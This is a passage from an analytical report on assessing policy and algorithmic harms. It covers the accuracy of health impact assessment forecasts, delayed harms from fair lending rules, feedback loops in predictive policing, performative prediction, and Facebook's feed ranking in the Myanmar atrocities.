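Vague wording also raises the score, because a vague prediction counts as accurate across a wide range of outcomes. The invented benefits office should expect about 150 extra evictions a year from its suspended payments. If its assessor writes that "some claimants may experience housing difficulties", the forecast will count as accurate whether there are five evictions or 5,000. A forecast of "100 to 200 more evictions within a year than among similar claimants" would count as wrong in both cases. The second forecast is far more useful, but it carries a much greater risk of a bad score.

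This probably explains part of the gap between the British and Australian results. Buckley restricted himself to predictions that could fail by a measurable amount. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show that British assessors were nearly twice as good. To compare assessors fairly, an auditor would have to report how many predictions could not be tested, and give more credit for a correct narrow range than for a correct wide one.

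All three audits are at least 25 years old, and models of noise and air pollution may well have improved since. Recent evaluations of HIA have mostly examined whether assessments influenced decisions, not whether their forecasts were accurate. *Effectiveness of Health Impact Assessments* (Dannenberg, 2016) brought together five large evaluations from the United States, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, covering about 200 assessments. The evaluators found that some assessments had changed decisions, and that assessments had also made officials more aware of health and given residents a stronger voice. An assessment can have all these effects even if its forecast is inaccurate. Green and colleagues searched for studies that compared an HIA's predictions with what happened after a policy took effect, and found none before their own.

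### Is a plausible forecast good enough?

In *Validity of predictions in health impact assessment*, Veerman, Mackenbach and Barendregt (2007) distinguish three ways in which a forecast can be valid. It has formal validity if the assessor applied the right methods correctly, plausibility if independent experts find the causal steps and their sizes believable, and predictive validity if events confirm it. They argue that assessors can usually establish formal validity and plausibility, but seldom predictive validity.

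Veerman's thesis describes why it is hard to check health forecasts against what happened. Health effects may take decades to appear. The Netherlands decided long ago to stop using asbestos, but cases of mesothelioma, the cancer it causes, were still rising when he wrote. Other influences, such as smoking, can hide the effect of a policy, and official statistics may be too coarse to show it. There is also often no comparison group.

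People also move. Parry and Stevens cite British communities where more than 20–30% of homes change owners or tenants each year. If a quarter of residents left every year at random, fewer than a quarter of the original population would remain after five years. But those who suffer most from a project may leave first, which would make the harm look smaller than it was.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, which makes it harder to check. If an assessor predicts an increase in road deaths and the council responds by lowering the speed limit, the prediction will be wrong because the council acted on it. Something similar happened during lockdown, when the UK government paid much of the wages of people who could not work. The income losses that Green and colleagues observed were therefore smaller than they would otherwise have been, although the two HIAs did not directly prompt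 the wage support.

Veerman's own work includes a forecast that no one could check against what happened. The EU used to pay for farmers' surplus fruit and vegetables to be taken off the market, and most of the produce was destroyed. He estimated that ending these payments would lengthen the average Dutch man's life by at most 3.8 days and the average woman's by at most 2.6. No health survey could detect a change that small among the other reasons people live longer. Experts can still check the spreadsheet and ask whether cheaper vegetables would lead people to eat more of them, and he thinks assessors will usually have to make do with checks like these.

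Petticrew and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this argument a few months before. They were replying to two other HIA specialists, John Kemm and Jayne Parry, who wrote in 2004 that predictive validity was of limited use because nobody can follow very long-term effects or observe the counterfactual. Petticrew and colleagues argued that plausible forecasts about health have often been wrong, so plausibility cannot replace a test. Parry and Stevens give the example of experts who once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly because the position resembled the one used in resuscitation. The advice turned out to be harmful.

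The hypermarket is their main example, though the statistical uncertainty makes it less decisive than they suggest. A panel of experts would very likely have approved a forecast of better diets in Springburn. The example still shows that agreement among forecasters, including 45 students with the same guide, is poor evidence that they are right.

Veerman compares an HIA to a daily weather forecast, which is meant to tell people which coat to wear, not to test the theory behind it. The comparison arguably also supports checking HIAs against outcomes. Meteorologists can trust today's forecast partly because they have checked thousands of earlier ones against the weather that followed. A single HIA need not test anything, but if no one ever checks HIAs, experts have little basis for deciding what is plausible.

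How much forecast accuracy matters depends on what a health impact assessment (HIA) is for. In *Health Impact Assessment and advocacy*, Veerman, Bekker and Mackenbach distinguish a broad kind of HIA, which aims to give people more say in decisions, from a tight kind, which aims to predict accurately and credibly. An accident forecast that is out by half may not matter to residents who use the assessment to win a pedestrian crossing, but it should matter a great deal to a government using it to choose between two policies.

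Plausibility is a weaker guide when a pathway has many steps. If an assessor is 80% sure of each of four independent steps, the chance that all four hold is only 41%. The review *Assessing the unintended health impacts of road transport policies and interventions* judged all the pathways it examined plausible but found little empirical support for them, mostly because nobody had done the research.

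The two sides disagree less about what to do. Veerman accepts that a researcher can often test an intermediate step, such as whether people buy more vegetables after a tax cut, even if the effect on heart disease can never be measured. He also suggests running a model on past data to see whether it reproduces what happened, though he knew of no HIA for which anyone had done this. Petticrew and colleagues want assessors to return to completed projects. Their Glasgow study also tested an intermediate step, since it measured diet and not heart disease.

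Testing an early step in a forecast can rule out more than it can confirm. Suppose a new store is expected to reduce heart disease by improving the diet of people nearby. If they eat more vegetables after a year, the forecast may still fail at a later step. But if their diet has not changed, the store cannot have reduced heart disease by improving it, and researchers know this without waiting twenty years.

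## Lending and policing algorithms whose harm builds over time

A bank or a police force may use an algorithm to make the same kind of decision every day, which can create a feedback loop. Researchers have little field data on such loops. They mostly study them with mathematical models and simulations, which let them change one assumption at a time and see which harms appear.

### When a loan hurts the borrower

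Much of the formal work on delayed harm from algorithms builds on *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018). Most earlier research on fairness in machine learning looked at a single moment, for example by comparing two groups' approval rates for loans. Liu and colleagues also modeled how the loan then changes the borrower's credit score.

Suppose a borrower repays with probability p, gains c points of credit score on repaying and loses d points on defaulting. Then:

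expected change in score = p × c − (1 − p) × d

Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the chance of repaying, the expected change is 225p − 150, so a loan raises a borrower's score on average only if p is above two thirds. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying loses 15 points on average. The approval looks like a benefit at first, but the harm comes later, when a lower score makes the next loan more expensive or impossible to get.

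If a default costs the bank four times as much as a repaid loan earns, the bank profits on average only from borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. A bank that cares only about profit will therefore refuse everyone whom a loan would hurt on average, but also people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, whom a loan would help. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bank never lowers a group's average score, provided that the ratio of the loss from a default to the gain from a repaid loan is higher for the bank than for the borrower. This condition is plausible for a bank that loses the whole sum on default and earns only interest on repayment, but it may not hold for a lender that makes most of its money from upfront fees.

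### How equal approval rates can lower a group's scores

One common fairness rule, demographic parity, requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 applicants. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. With the same point values, a loan changes their scores by an average of +52.5, +7.5 and −37.5 respectively. The bank approves the safest applicants first.

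| Applicants approved | Average change across all 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 | Improvement |
| 50 | +12.75 | Improvement, and more than under the bank's own choice |
| 70 | +5.25 | Relative harm |
| 90 | −2.25 | Active harm |

Active harm means that the group's average credit score falls. Relative harm means that the average ends up lower than it would have if the bank had maximised its profit, even if it still rises. A modest increase in approvals helps this group, because the bank had been refusing people who would have gained from a loan. A large increase gives loans to so many people who are likely to default that their losses outweigh the other borrowers' gains.

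How much demographic parity increases lending to a disadvantaged group depends on the two groups' relative sizes. The bank must approve both groups at the same rate, so it chooses the rate that earns it the most overall. If the better-off group is much larger, that rate will be close to the one the bank would have chosen for that group alone. A small, disadvantaged group is therefore the most likely to get too many loans.

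Liu and colleagues tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using the repayment rates of black and white borrowers at each score. Equal approval rates caused active harm to the black group when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, but not when it cost ten times that profit. At the higher cost, the bank breaks even only if about 91% of borrowers repay, so it approves a smaller share of both groups.

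They also tested equal opportunity, a rule that equalises approval rates only among people who would repay. It caused no active harm in either case, but they prove that in some populations it can lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule.

Fairness rules do not necessarily backfire. Liu and colleagues show that if a bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, equal approval rates cause harm in fewer situations. Their main model also treats a refusal as harmless, although a refused applicant may turn to a worse lender. A credit score is only a stand-in for a person's welfare. Someone who defaults on a loan that paid for an operation may still be better off for having borrowed.

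### What happens if the numbers change

The repayment rates in the study come from data, but the 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting are assumptions. If a default lowers a score by 75 points instead of 150, the expected change becomes 150p − 75 and the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. The borrower with a 60% chance of repaying now gains 15 points on average instead of losing 15. In the invented group of 100, approving 90 people would raise the average score by 21 points, so the active harm disappears even though borrowers' chances of repaying are unchanged.

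Later papers set the score changes for repayment and default differently. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) moves a borrower up one unit for repaying and down one unit for defaulting, so the break-even repayment probability is 50%. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) keeps the loss at 150 points and tries gains of 37.5, 75 and 150, which give break-even probabilities of 80%, 67% and 50%.

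Valdrighi and colleagues asked whether a bank that chose a balance between profit and fairness before launch would still want that balance once its loans had changed people's scores. They measured fairness by the refusal rate of the worse-off group. In all three settings, a bank that gave fairness little or no weight could have made more profit, with no loss of fairness, by giving it more weight, because some of the extra borrowers repay and come back as safer customers. Before launch, the bank's most profitable cut-off for black applicants was a score of about 655. After launch, the strictest cut-off that no fairer policy beat on profit was about 620, 580 or 550, depending on the setting, and it was lower when repayment raised scores more.

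These results are more favourable to fairness rules than those of Liu and colleagues, but the two papers are compatible. In the invented group, raising approvals from 20 to 50 helps and raising them to 90 hurts. Valdrighi and colleagues mostly show that the bank's own choice is often too strict, and Liu and colleagues show that a fairness rule can overshoot. Both papers rely on the same 2003 scores, and neither measured what a loan did to anyone's score.

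Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's measured accuracy can improve while its borrowers' prospects get worse, so monitoring accuracy alone would miss the harm. In an extreme version of their simulation, a default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points and scores could never rise. As the lender approved more black applicants who were likely to default, its measured accuracy improved. Borrowers who defaulted had such low scores that the lender refused them next time, and those refusals counted as correct decisions.

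### Patrols that record crime where they go

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can send patrols there. It learns from recorded crime, and officers record more crime in the places they visit. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this feedback loop as balls in an urn.

In the simplest version, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn contains a ball for every crime on record, coloured by neighbourhood. Each morning somebody draws a ball to decide where the officer goes and then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gets another ball of that colour. Suppose that the neighbourhoods have identical crime, that each starts with one ball, and that the officer finds one crime on every visit. One possible run goes like this:

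| Day | Chance that the officer goes to A | Officer goes to | Balls afterwards (A to B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 67% | A | 3 to 1 |
| 3 | 75% | A | 4 to 1 |

On the fourth day the chance is 80%. The probability of this run is one half times two thirds times three quarters, or 25%, and a run in which B gets all the visits is just as likely. So half the time, after three days one of two identical neighbourhoods has an 80% chance of the next patrol.

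The split eventually settles, but it has no tendency to move towards 50%. If the urn starts with one ball for each area, every long-run split is equally likely. If it starts with a large number of records, it mostly preserves the initial imbalance. The two areas of Oakland, California, with the most drug crime on record had 609 and 379 incidents. Even if crime in the two areas had been identical from then on, the officer would have kept going to the first on about 62% of days.

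Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends the officer only to the area with 11%. This can take extremely long in the basic urn, where records never expire. At these rates, starting from an even split, the higher-crime area's records would have to grow by a factor of about a hundred billion before that area got 91% of the patrols. The shift is much faster if the crime rates are further apart or if old records drop out. In a simulation with estimated drug crime for the two Oakland areas, each record had a 1% chance of expiring after each round. Within 1,000 days, nearly all patrols went to the first area, which had 56.7% of the crime.

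Residents also report crimes, whether or not police are nearby. If these reports and officers' own discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols. That is still too many, but a much smaller error than 100%. This result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, which the researchers doubt.

They also propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover before updating the forecast, in proportion to how often patrols visit each area. If patrols go to one area 90% of the time, the force discards 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those from the area that gets the other patrols. More visits then no longer give an area more weight in the forecast. In the urn simulations, this brought patrols back to the true proportions. When the team applied it to the published algorithm of PredPol, then a leading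 vendor, the forecasts fluctuated around the right proportions but remained noisy.

### Oakland, Baltimore and Los Angeles

The best-known simulation using a real city's records comes from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). To estimate drug crime without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, a set of imaginary residents who match the census. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income districts as elsewhere.

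Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent patrols to where black residents lived about twice as often as to where white residents lived, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This disparity came from an imbalance already in the records, not from feedback, although it is often cited as evidence of a feedback loop. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which they increased recorded crime by 20% in every targeted area. The gap between predicted crime in targeted areas and in other areas then grew over the year. The direction of that result is convincing, but its size depends on the 20% increase, which they chose for the demonstration.

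Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the human rights research group HRDAG, one of the study's authors replied that most drug use happens indoors and that they chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on it. The first answer only partly meets the objection, because people may use drugs indoors but far from home, such as at a nightclub in another district. The FAQ also argues that extra patrols would distort the records even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. This is right about feedback, but the comparison between black and white residents still depends on those estimates.

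The Oakland study also doesn't compare the software with what police would do without it. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) make that comparison for Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They simulated 300 days of patrols under PredPol's method and under ordinary hot-spot policing, in which a force maps recent crime and sends officers where it is most concentrated. They tried eight settings, with different numbers of officers, types of crime and rules on residents' reports.

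Hot-spot policing also had a feedback loop. PredPol's method detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest gap in average police presence between black and white neighbourhoods in five. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. Their evidence on speed is mixed, though, because on one measure of racial bias a hot-spot map of the past month's crime drifted fastest in five settings. In some settings patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, which the Oakland results would not have suggested.

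Like most work in this field, the Baltimore simulation uses crimes recorded by police as the "real" crimes, so its benchmark already includes any imbalance in past policing. The 50% chance that one officer detects a crime is also an assumption. Still, an assessor who used only the Oakland study would probably have advised Baltimore to keep its old method, without knowing that the old method might have the same problem.

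There is less evidence from real deployments. The Markup (2021) attributed the shortage of independent reviews to companies' refusal to release raw data. It obtained actual PredPol forecasts, and its *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports that in Haverhill, Massachusetts, the software directed patrols to neighbourhoods with three times the city's average share of Latino residents. These data can't show whether earlier patrols had caused the forecasts, or how much crime those neighbourhoods really had.

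A randomised trial in Los Angeles comes closest to a proper test. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared days on which an algorithm chose 20 hot spots with days on which a human analyst did. According to Semsar and colleagues, the trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two. This is good evidence that switching from the analyst to the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more biased, but poor evidence about feedback, because the trial did not follow how patrols concentrated over the long term. Records from both kinds of day presumably also went into the same database, so any distortion the algorithm caused could have influenced the analyst's later choices.

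### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Lending and policing are both examples of performative prediction, in which acting on a forecast changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, express the idea in one formula:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for a person's data and outcome, ℓ for the size of the error, and E for the average. Ordinary machine learning assumes that people come from a fixed population D, but this formula uses D(θ), the population that exists once the model is in use. PR, the performative risk, is the model's average error on the population it has helped to create.

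Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges high interest to people it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. With invented numbers, suppose 10% of a group would default at the standard interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.2 points of real risk through higher interest. The bank predicts 10%, and 12% default. It retrains the model on that data and predicts 12%, and 12.4% default. After a few more rounds, the predicted and actual default rates both settle at 12.5%.

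At that point the forecast is exactly right, but the interest rate has caused 2.5% of borrowers to default, a quarter more defaults than at the standard rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the error function is well behaved and people's outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview, compares stable points to echo chambers, since the data collected after launch never contradict the model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that predictors can shape outcomes and still pass statistical tests of accuracy, and it asks whether such predictors are valuable at all.

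Other forecasts defeat themselves. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a fastest-route prediction that fails because too many drivers follow it. Drivers complain about the traffic jam, so the company has a good chance of finding out. A self-fulfilling forecast produces no such signal, so it is more dangerous when an assessor relies on monitoring after launch.

The newest theory also suggests that collecting more data won't by itself solve the problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a trade-off between changing the world with a model and learning about the world from it. The paper illustrates this with real data on how forecasts were used to assign people to job training, but its results concern how well a model generalises, not whether the training helped anyone.

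### From a possible harm to a measured one

A simulation may be the only way to study a feedback loop before launch, because historical data cannot show the effects of an untried policy. *FairSense* (2025) proposes running such simulations while a system is being designed. In its policing case, patrols go to the 50 areas with the highest predicted crime, and the simulation tracks how far districts diverge in over-policing.

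A simulation is most useful to an assessor when it identifies the assumption on which the harm depends. In the invented group of 100 applicants, the bank can expect 59 repayments and 31 defaults if it approves 90 people. With each repayment raising a borrower's score by 75 points, the group's average score falls only if each default lowers a score by more than about 143 points. This threshold is more useful than a warning that "equal approval rates may cause harm", because the bank can check it against its own records. The worry largely disappears if past defaults lowered borrowers' scores by 60 points, but if they lowered them by 200, the bank should change the policy before launch.

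Many banks already have a suitable comparison group. If a bank approves everyone with a score of 620 and refuses everyone with 619, the two sets of applicants are nearly identical except for the loan. Comparing their scores two years later would show how a loan affects people near the cut-off, the group a small change in policy would affect. It would also test the assumption that a refusal does no harm. It would not show how a loan affects people with much lower scores. To learn that, the bank would have to lower the cut-off gradually and track the results.

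A police force could send a small share of its patrols to places chosen at random. Ensign and colleagues point out that an officer who visits areas at random would learn their true crime rates, because the visits would not depend on earlier records. The drawback is that some patrols would go to quiet streets. To measure the feedback itself, researchers would need to assign whole districts to the software for a year or more and keep their records separate, since alternating days with and without the software would mix the two sets of records.

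Such a trial is no longer possible in Los Angeles. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that the city's police stopped using PredPol in the spring of 2020, after about a decade, and that Oakland's council banned predictive policing in January 2021. Researchers could still study what changed after a programme ended. If crimes discovered by officers fell in the formerly targeted blocks while residents' calls stayed level, that would suggest that the patrols had been producing part of the crime record. The pandemic began that spring and changed both crime and policing, so a researcher would need to compare those blocks with similar ones that PredPol had seldom targeted.

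## Social media ranking, from Myanmar to the EU's risk reports

A social network's ranking algorithm works in a loop much like a patrol forecast, because it learns from what people click and also controls what they can click. This loop also includes the people who write posts, since they can see what does well and write more of it. The worst harm attributed to such a loop happened in Myanmar.

In August 2017, after an armed Rohingya group attacked security posts, Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. Soldiers killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. In September 2018, a fact-finding mission told the UN Human Rights Council that there was enough evidence to investigate senior officers for genocide. The mission also said that Facebook had been useful to people who wanted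 to spread hate, in a country where Facebook was the internet for most users.

### The pathway in Myanmar

Facebook orders each user's news feed by scores that predict how the user will react to each post. Amnesty International's 2022 investigation, *The social atrocity*, quotes leaked internal documents about these scores. In December 2019 an employee wrote that the system also predicted what users would share, and that a comment saying the user hated a post could raise the post's score.

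The suspected pathway begins with a post that calls the Rohingya terrorists. It draws angry comments and shares, so Facebook shows it to more people. Other users notice the attention it gets and write similar posts. Readers who see little else come to think that everybody shares this view, and some of them attack their Rohingya neighbours or support the army's attacks on them.

After riots in Mandalay in 2014, Facebook tried to interrupt this pathway by helping local activists make "flower speech" stickers, which users could put under hateful posts as a protest. Matt Schissler, an academic in Yangon, said that the algorithm counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so spread it further.

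Facebook also changed which articles were profitable to publish. Around 2016 it began paying websites in Myanmar for articles that people read inside Facebook, based on clicks and views, under a scheme called Instant Articles. Amnesty International cites research by Victoire Rio, a digital rights specialist, on the ten websites in Myanmar with the most engagement on Facebook. Six belonged to established news media in 2015, two in 2017 and none in 2018. Rio saw many of the new clickbait sites spread claims, for example that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques. Some owners had no political motive and wanted only the money, which could reach ten times the average salary.

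Myanmar's army itself wrote much of the anti-Rohingya material on Facebook. The IIMM is the UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions over crimes in Myanmar. Its report *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017. The pages often shared administrators and internet addresses, and sometimes published the same material within minutes. The investigators concluded that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the army. They counted 10,485 items of hate speech on the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

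| Step in the pathway | Main evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts by expected engagement | The company's own documents | Established |
| The army secretly spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook | Shared administrators, addresses and posts | Established |
| Ranking gave such posts a larger audience in 2017 | Activists' observations, and documents mostly from later years | Likely, but of unknown size |
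| The posts made some people readier to attack the Rohingya or to approve of attacks | Interviews and local incidents | Likely, but of unknown size |
| The army would have killed or expelled fewer people without Facebook | No direct evidence | Unknown |

The third step has not been proven, though public debate often treats it as if it had. The clearest document about Myanmar shows that more than 70% of the views of a video by U Wirathu, a monk known for his speeches against the Rohingya, came from Facebook's automatic recommendations. But that was in 2020, and the recommendations were for videos that play one after another, not for posts in the news feed. For 2017, the evidence is mainly the memories of people who were there, such as an aid worker who recalled seeing the vilest posts first. It would be odd if the algorithms had favoured such posts in 2014 and 2020 but not in between. Still,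 nobody outside the company can tell whether ranking doubled the audience for these posts or increased it by a tenth.

Some of the best evidence for the fourth step has little to do with ranking. In September 2017, one chain message warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack them, and another warned Muslims that Buddhists were about to attack. Mobs then attacked Muslim homes, shops and a mosque in two towns, reportedly because of the messages. People forwarded the messages themselves, so a feed in date order would probably not have stopped them from spreading.

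The last step is the hardest to judge because the army was behind both the posts and the killing, so hateful posts would have come before the violence even if they had influenced no one. The UN mission traced the army's practice of destroying villages back to the 1960s, and soldiers under orders did not need Facebook posts to prompt them to attack. But civilians joined in the looting, burning and killing in some villages, and public approval may have encouraged the generals to go further. Facebook probably made the violence worse, but the evidence doesn't allow an estimate of how much.

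### What the UN and Facebook's assessors concluded

In March 2018 the chairman of the UN mission, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). Six months later, the mission's written report more cautiously called that role "significant" and asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence. Facebook had been unable to give the mission country-specific figures on hate speech. Chris Sidoti, a member of the mission, later told Amnesty International that the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked.

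Facebook commissioned an impact assessment from BSR, a non-profit organisation. BSR worked on its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) between May and September 2018, and Facebook published it that November, more than a year after the clearance operations began. By then Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar. BSR's staff visited twice, consulted about 60 people, and gave sensible advice on matters such as hiring Burmese speakers and preparing for the 2020 election. But an assessment at that stage could only describe the harm already done and try to limit future harm.

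BSR assessed Facebook's involvement using three categories from the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. A company may cause a harm, contribute to it, or be linked to it through its products. The principles expect a company to help remedy harms it caused or contributed to, but not harms it is only linked to. BSR decided that Facebook was only linked to the hate speech, since users had written it. Amnesty International concluded that the company had "substantially contributed" to the harm and owed the survivors a remedy.

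BSR's decision is hard to reconcile with another part of its assessment. BSR says that Facebook contributes to a violation of free expression when it deletes a lawful post by mistake, because the deletion is Facebook's own act. Putting a post at the top of somebody's feed is also Facebook's act. A Facebook employee made the same point in March 2020, writing that "there is no such thing as inaction on Feed". As with the NSA outage, the classification of the harm depends on which act the assessor has in mind. Facebook only provides a useful product if the act is writing the post, but it is one of the actors if the act is ranking it.

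BSR recommended that Facebook study how hate speech spread in Myanmar, but did not examine Facebook's ranking. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), published on the legal blog Opinio Juris, argued that BSR's assessment sidestepped the difficult questions that the UN mission had raised. Facebook (2018) accepted BSR's conclusion that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

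### Five years of warnings

Showing that Facebook could have foreseen the harm is much easier than showing how much of it Facebook caused. In November 2012, Htaike Htaike Aung of the Myanmar technology organisation MIDO raised hate speech with Facebook's director of global public policy at a conference in Baku. She raised it again in Bali a year later. The activists also emailed to ask how to get dangerous posts reviewed, and they write in myanmarinternet.info's *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022) that nobody replied.

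In July 2014, a rumour on Facebook that two Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman preceded the riots in Mandalay. Aid workers tried to alert the company through a private group but got no reply. When the government blocked Facebook on the third day, Schissler contacted the company about the block and got an immediate reply. According to Amnesty International, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the whole country around that time, and he or she worked in Dublin.

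The warnings also became more specific. In March 2015 Schissler gave a presentation at Facebook's headquarters on how posts were getting people killed. Over lunch an employee asked him whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he said it could. Two months later David Madden, who had founded a technology centre in Yangon, told Facebook staff that the platform might play the role that radio had played in Rwanda, where broadcasters incited the 1994 genocide. He repeated the comparison in January 2017, seven months before the clearance operations.

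A commander with this much notice could not have called the harm unforeseeable. Facebook planned to have 100 staff working on Myanmar by the end of 2018, so it could surely have afforded more than one moderator in 2014. A defender of the company might reply that it hears alarming predictions from many countries, and that people remember only the ones that come true. This reply has some merit, since nobody has published a list of the warnings that did not come true, but it would be stronger if the precaution had been expensive.

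Adding staff did not solve the problem permanently. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) followed 232 Facebook posts that the group judged to be hate speech under international standards. Facebook removed about half. The group then reported the rest and appealed when Facebook refused to remove them, but most stayed up.

### What experiments on feeds have found

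Facebook has long been able to measure the effects of ranking by changing the feed for some users at random and comparing them with everyone else. The employee who described the scoring system in December 2019 mentioned experiments of this kind. When the company switched off the models that predict what users will share, its measures of misinformation and hate improved. This result supports the third step of the Myanmar pathway, at least in general, but it doesn't show whether readers changed their minds.

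Outside academics worked with the company on that question during the 2020 US election and published the results in 2023. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested feeds in date order in one trial and feeds without reshared posts in another. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ran a trial that reduced what users saw from sources that shared their politics by about a third. Two later trials took place on X, formerly Twitter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) worked without X's help, using a browser tool to move hostile partisan posts up or down the feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned users to X's algorithmic feed or to its date-order feed.

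| Trial | Users | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Newest posts first | 3 months | No detectable change in polarisation |
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook | No reshared posts | 3 months | No detectable change in polarisation |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less from like-minded sources | 3 months | No detectable change in polarisation |
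| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | More or fewer hostile partisan posts | 10 days | Feelings towards the other party moved by about 2 points out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | About 5,000 on X | Algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | Switching on moved some opinions to the right; switching off had no comparable effect |

The results are less contradictory than they seem, because the trials changed different things. On Facebook, a chronological feed contained fewer insults but more material from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these changes may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues altered only the kind of post they expected to matter. A shift of two points out of 100 is small, though fairly large for ten days, and we don't know whether it would last or grow over a year.

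The lopsided result from X is the most interesting for an assessor because it suggests that a trial that removes an algorithm for three months can miss the effects it had in earlier years. Users who had the algorithm switched on were about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans care about. They also began following conservative activists whom the algorithm had shown them. People who switch the algorithm off keep the accounts they already follow, so much of its influence stays in the feed. The same limitation applies to the Facebook trials, whose participants had mostly used ranked feeds for a long time.

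Facebook took emergency measures to limit misinformation around the 2020 election, so the ordinary feed used for comparison in its trials probably contained less misinformation than usual.

### Why a trial on individuals can miss the main effect

A randomised trial normally assumes that treating one person leaves everyone else unaffected. Statisticians call a breach of this assumption interference, and it is common on social networks. If ranking makes one user angrier, her friends see angrier posts, whichever version of the feed they have. Publishers and politicians also adjust to the whole audience, without knowing who is in a trial.

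In a simple model, a user's hostility towards the other party depends on her own feed and on everyone else's:

hostility = c + a × T + b × s

Here T is 1 if the user has the ranked feed and 0 if she does not, and s is the share of all users who have it. The number a is the effect of her own feed, b is the effect that reaches her through other people, and c is the level of hostility with no ranking at all. A trial compares users with T = 1 and users with T = 0 at the same moment, when s is the same for both groups, so b × s cancels out and the trial measures a. But a company that introduces ranking for everybody changes both T and s from 0 to 1, so the full effect is a + b.

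Suppose that a is 1 point and b is 4. The trial measures 1 point, perhaps too little to distinguish from zero, while the real effect of ranking on the country is 5. A trial could also overstate the good that a feed in date order would do, because if everyone had one, publishers might post every ten minutes to stay near the top. The null results of 2020 are therefore good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months does little to that person's politics, but weak evidence about what ranking has done to politics as a whole.

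In Myanmar, b may well have been the larger part. Instant Articles had its effect through website owners, who responded to their total income from clicks. If Facebook had hidden the articles from a random 1% of users, the owners would have kept writing the same stories, and users in both groups would still have lived among people who had read them.

Researchers can estimate part of b by randomising whole towns or groups of friends, so that most of the people around a user have the same feed as she does. This doesn't capture national newspapers or party leaders, who write for every town at once. For them, researchers can only compare countries, for example when a company introduces a payment scheme in some countries a year before others. The estimate would be rough because there are few countries and they differ in many ways, but a company that already launches its products in stages could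 get it with almost no extra effort.

### Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act

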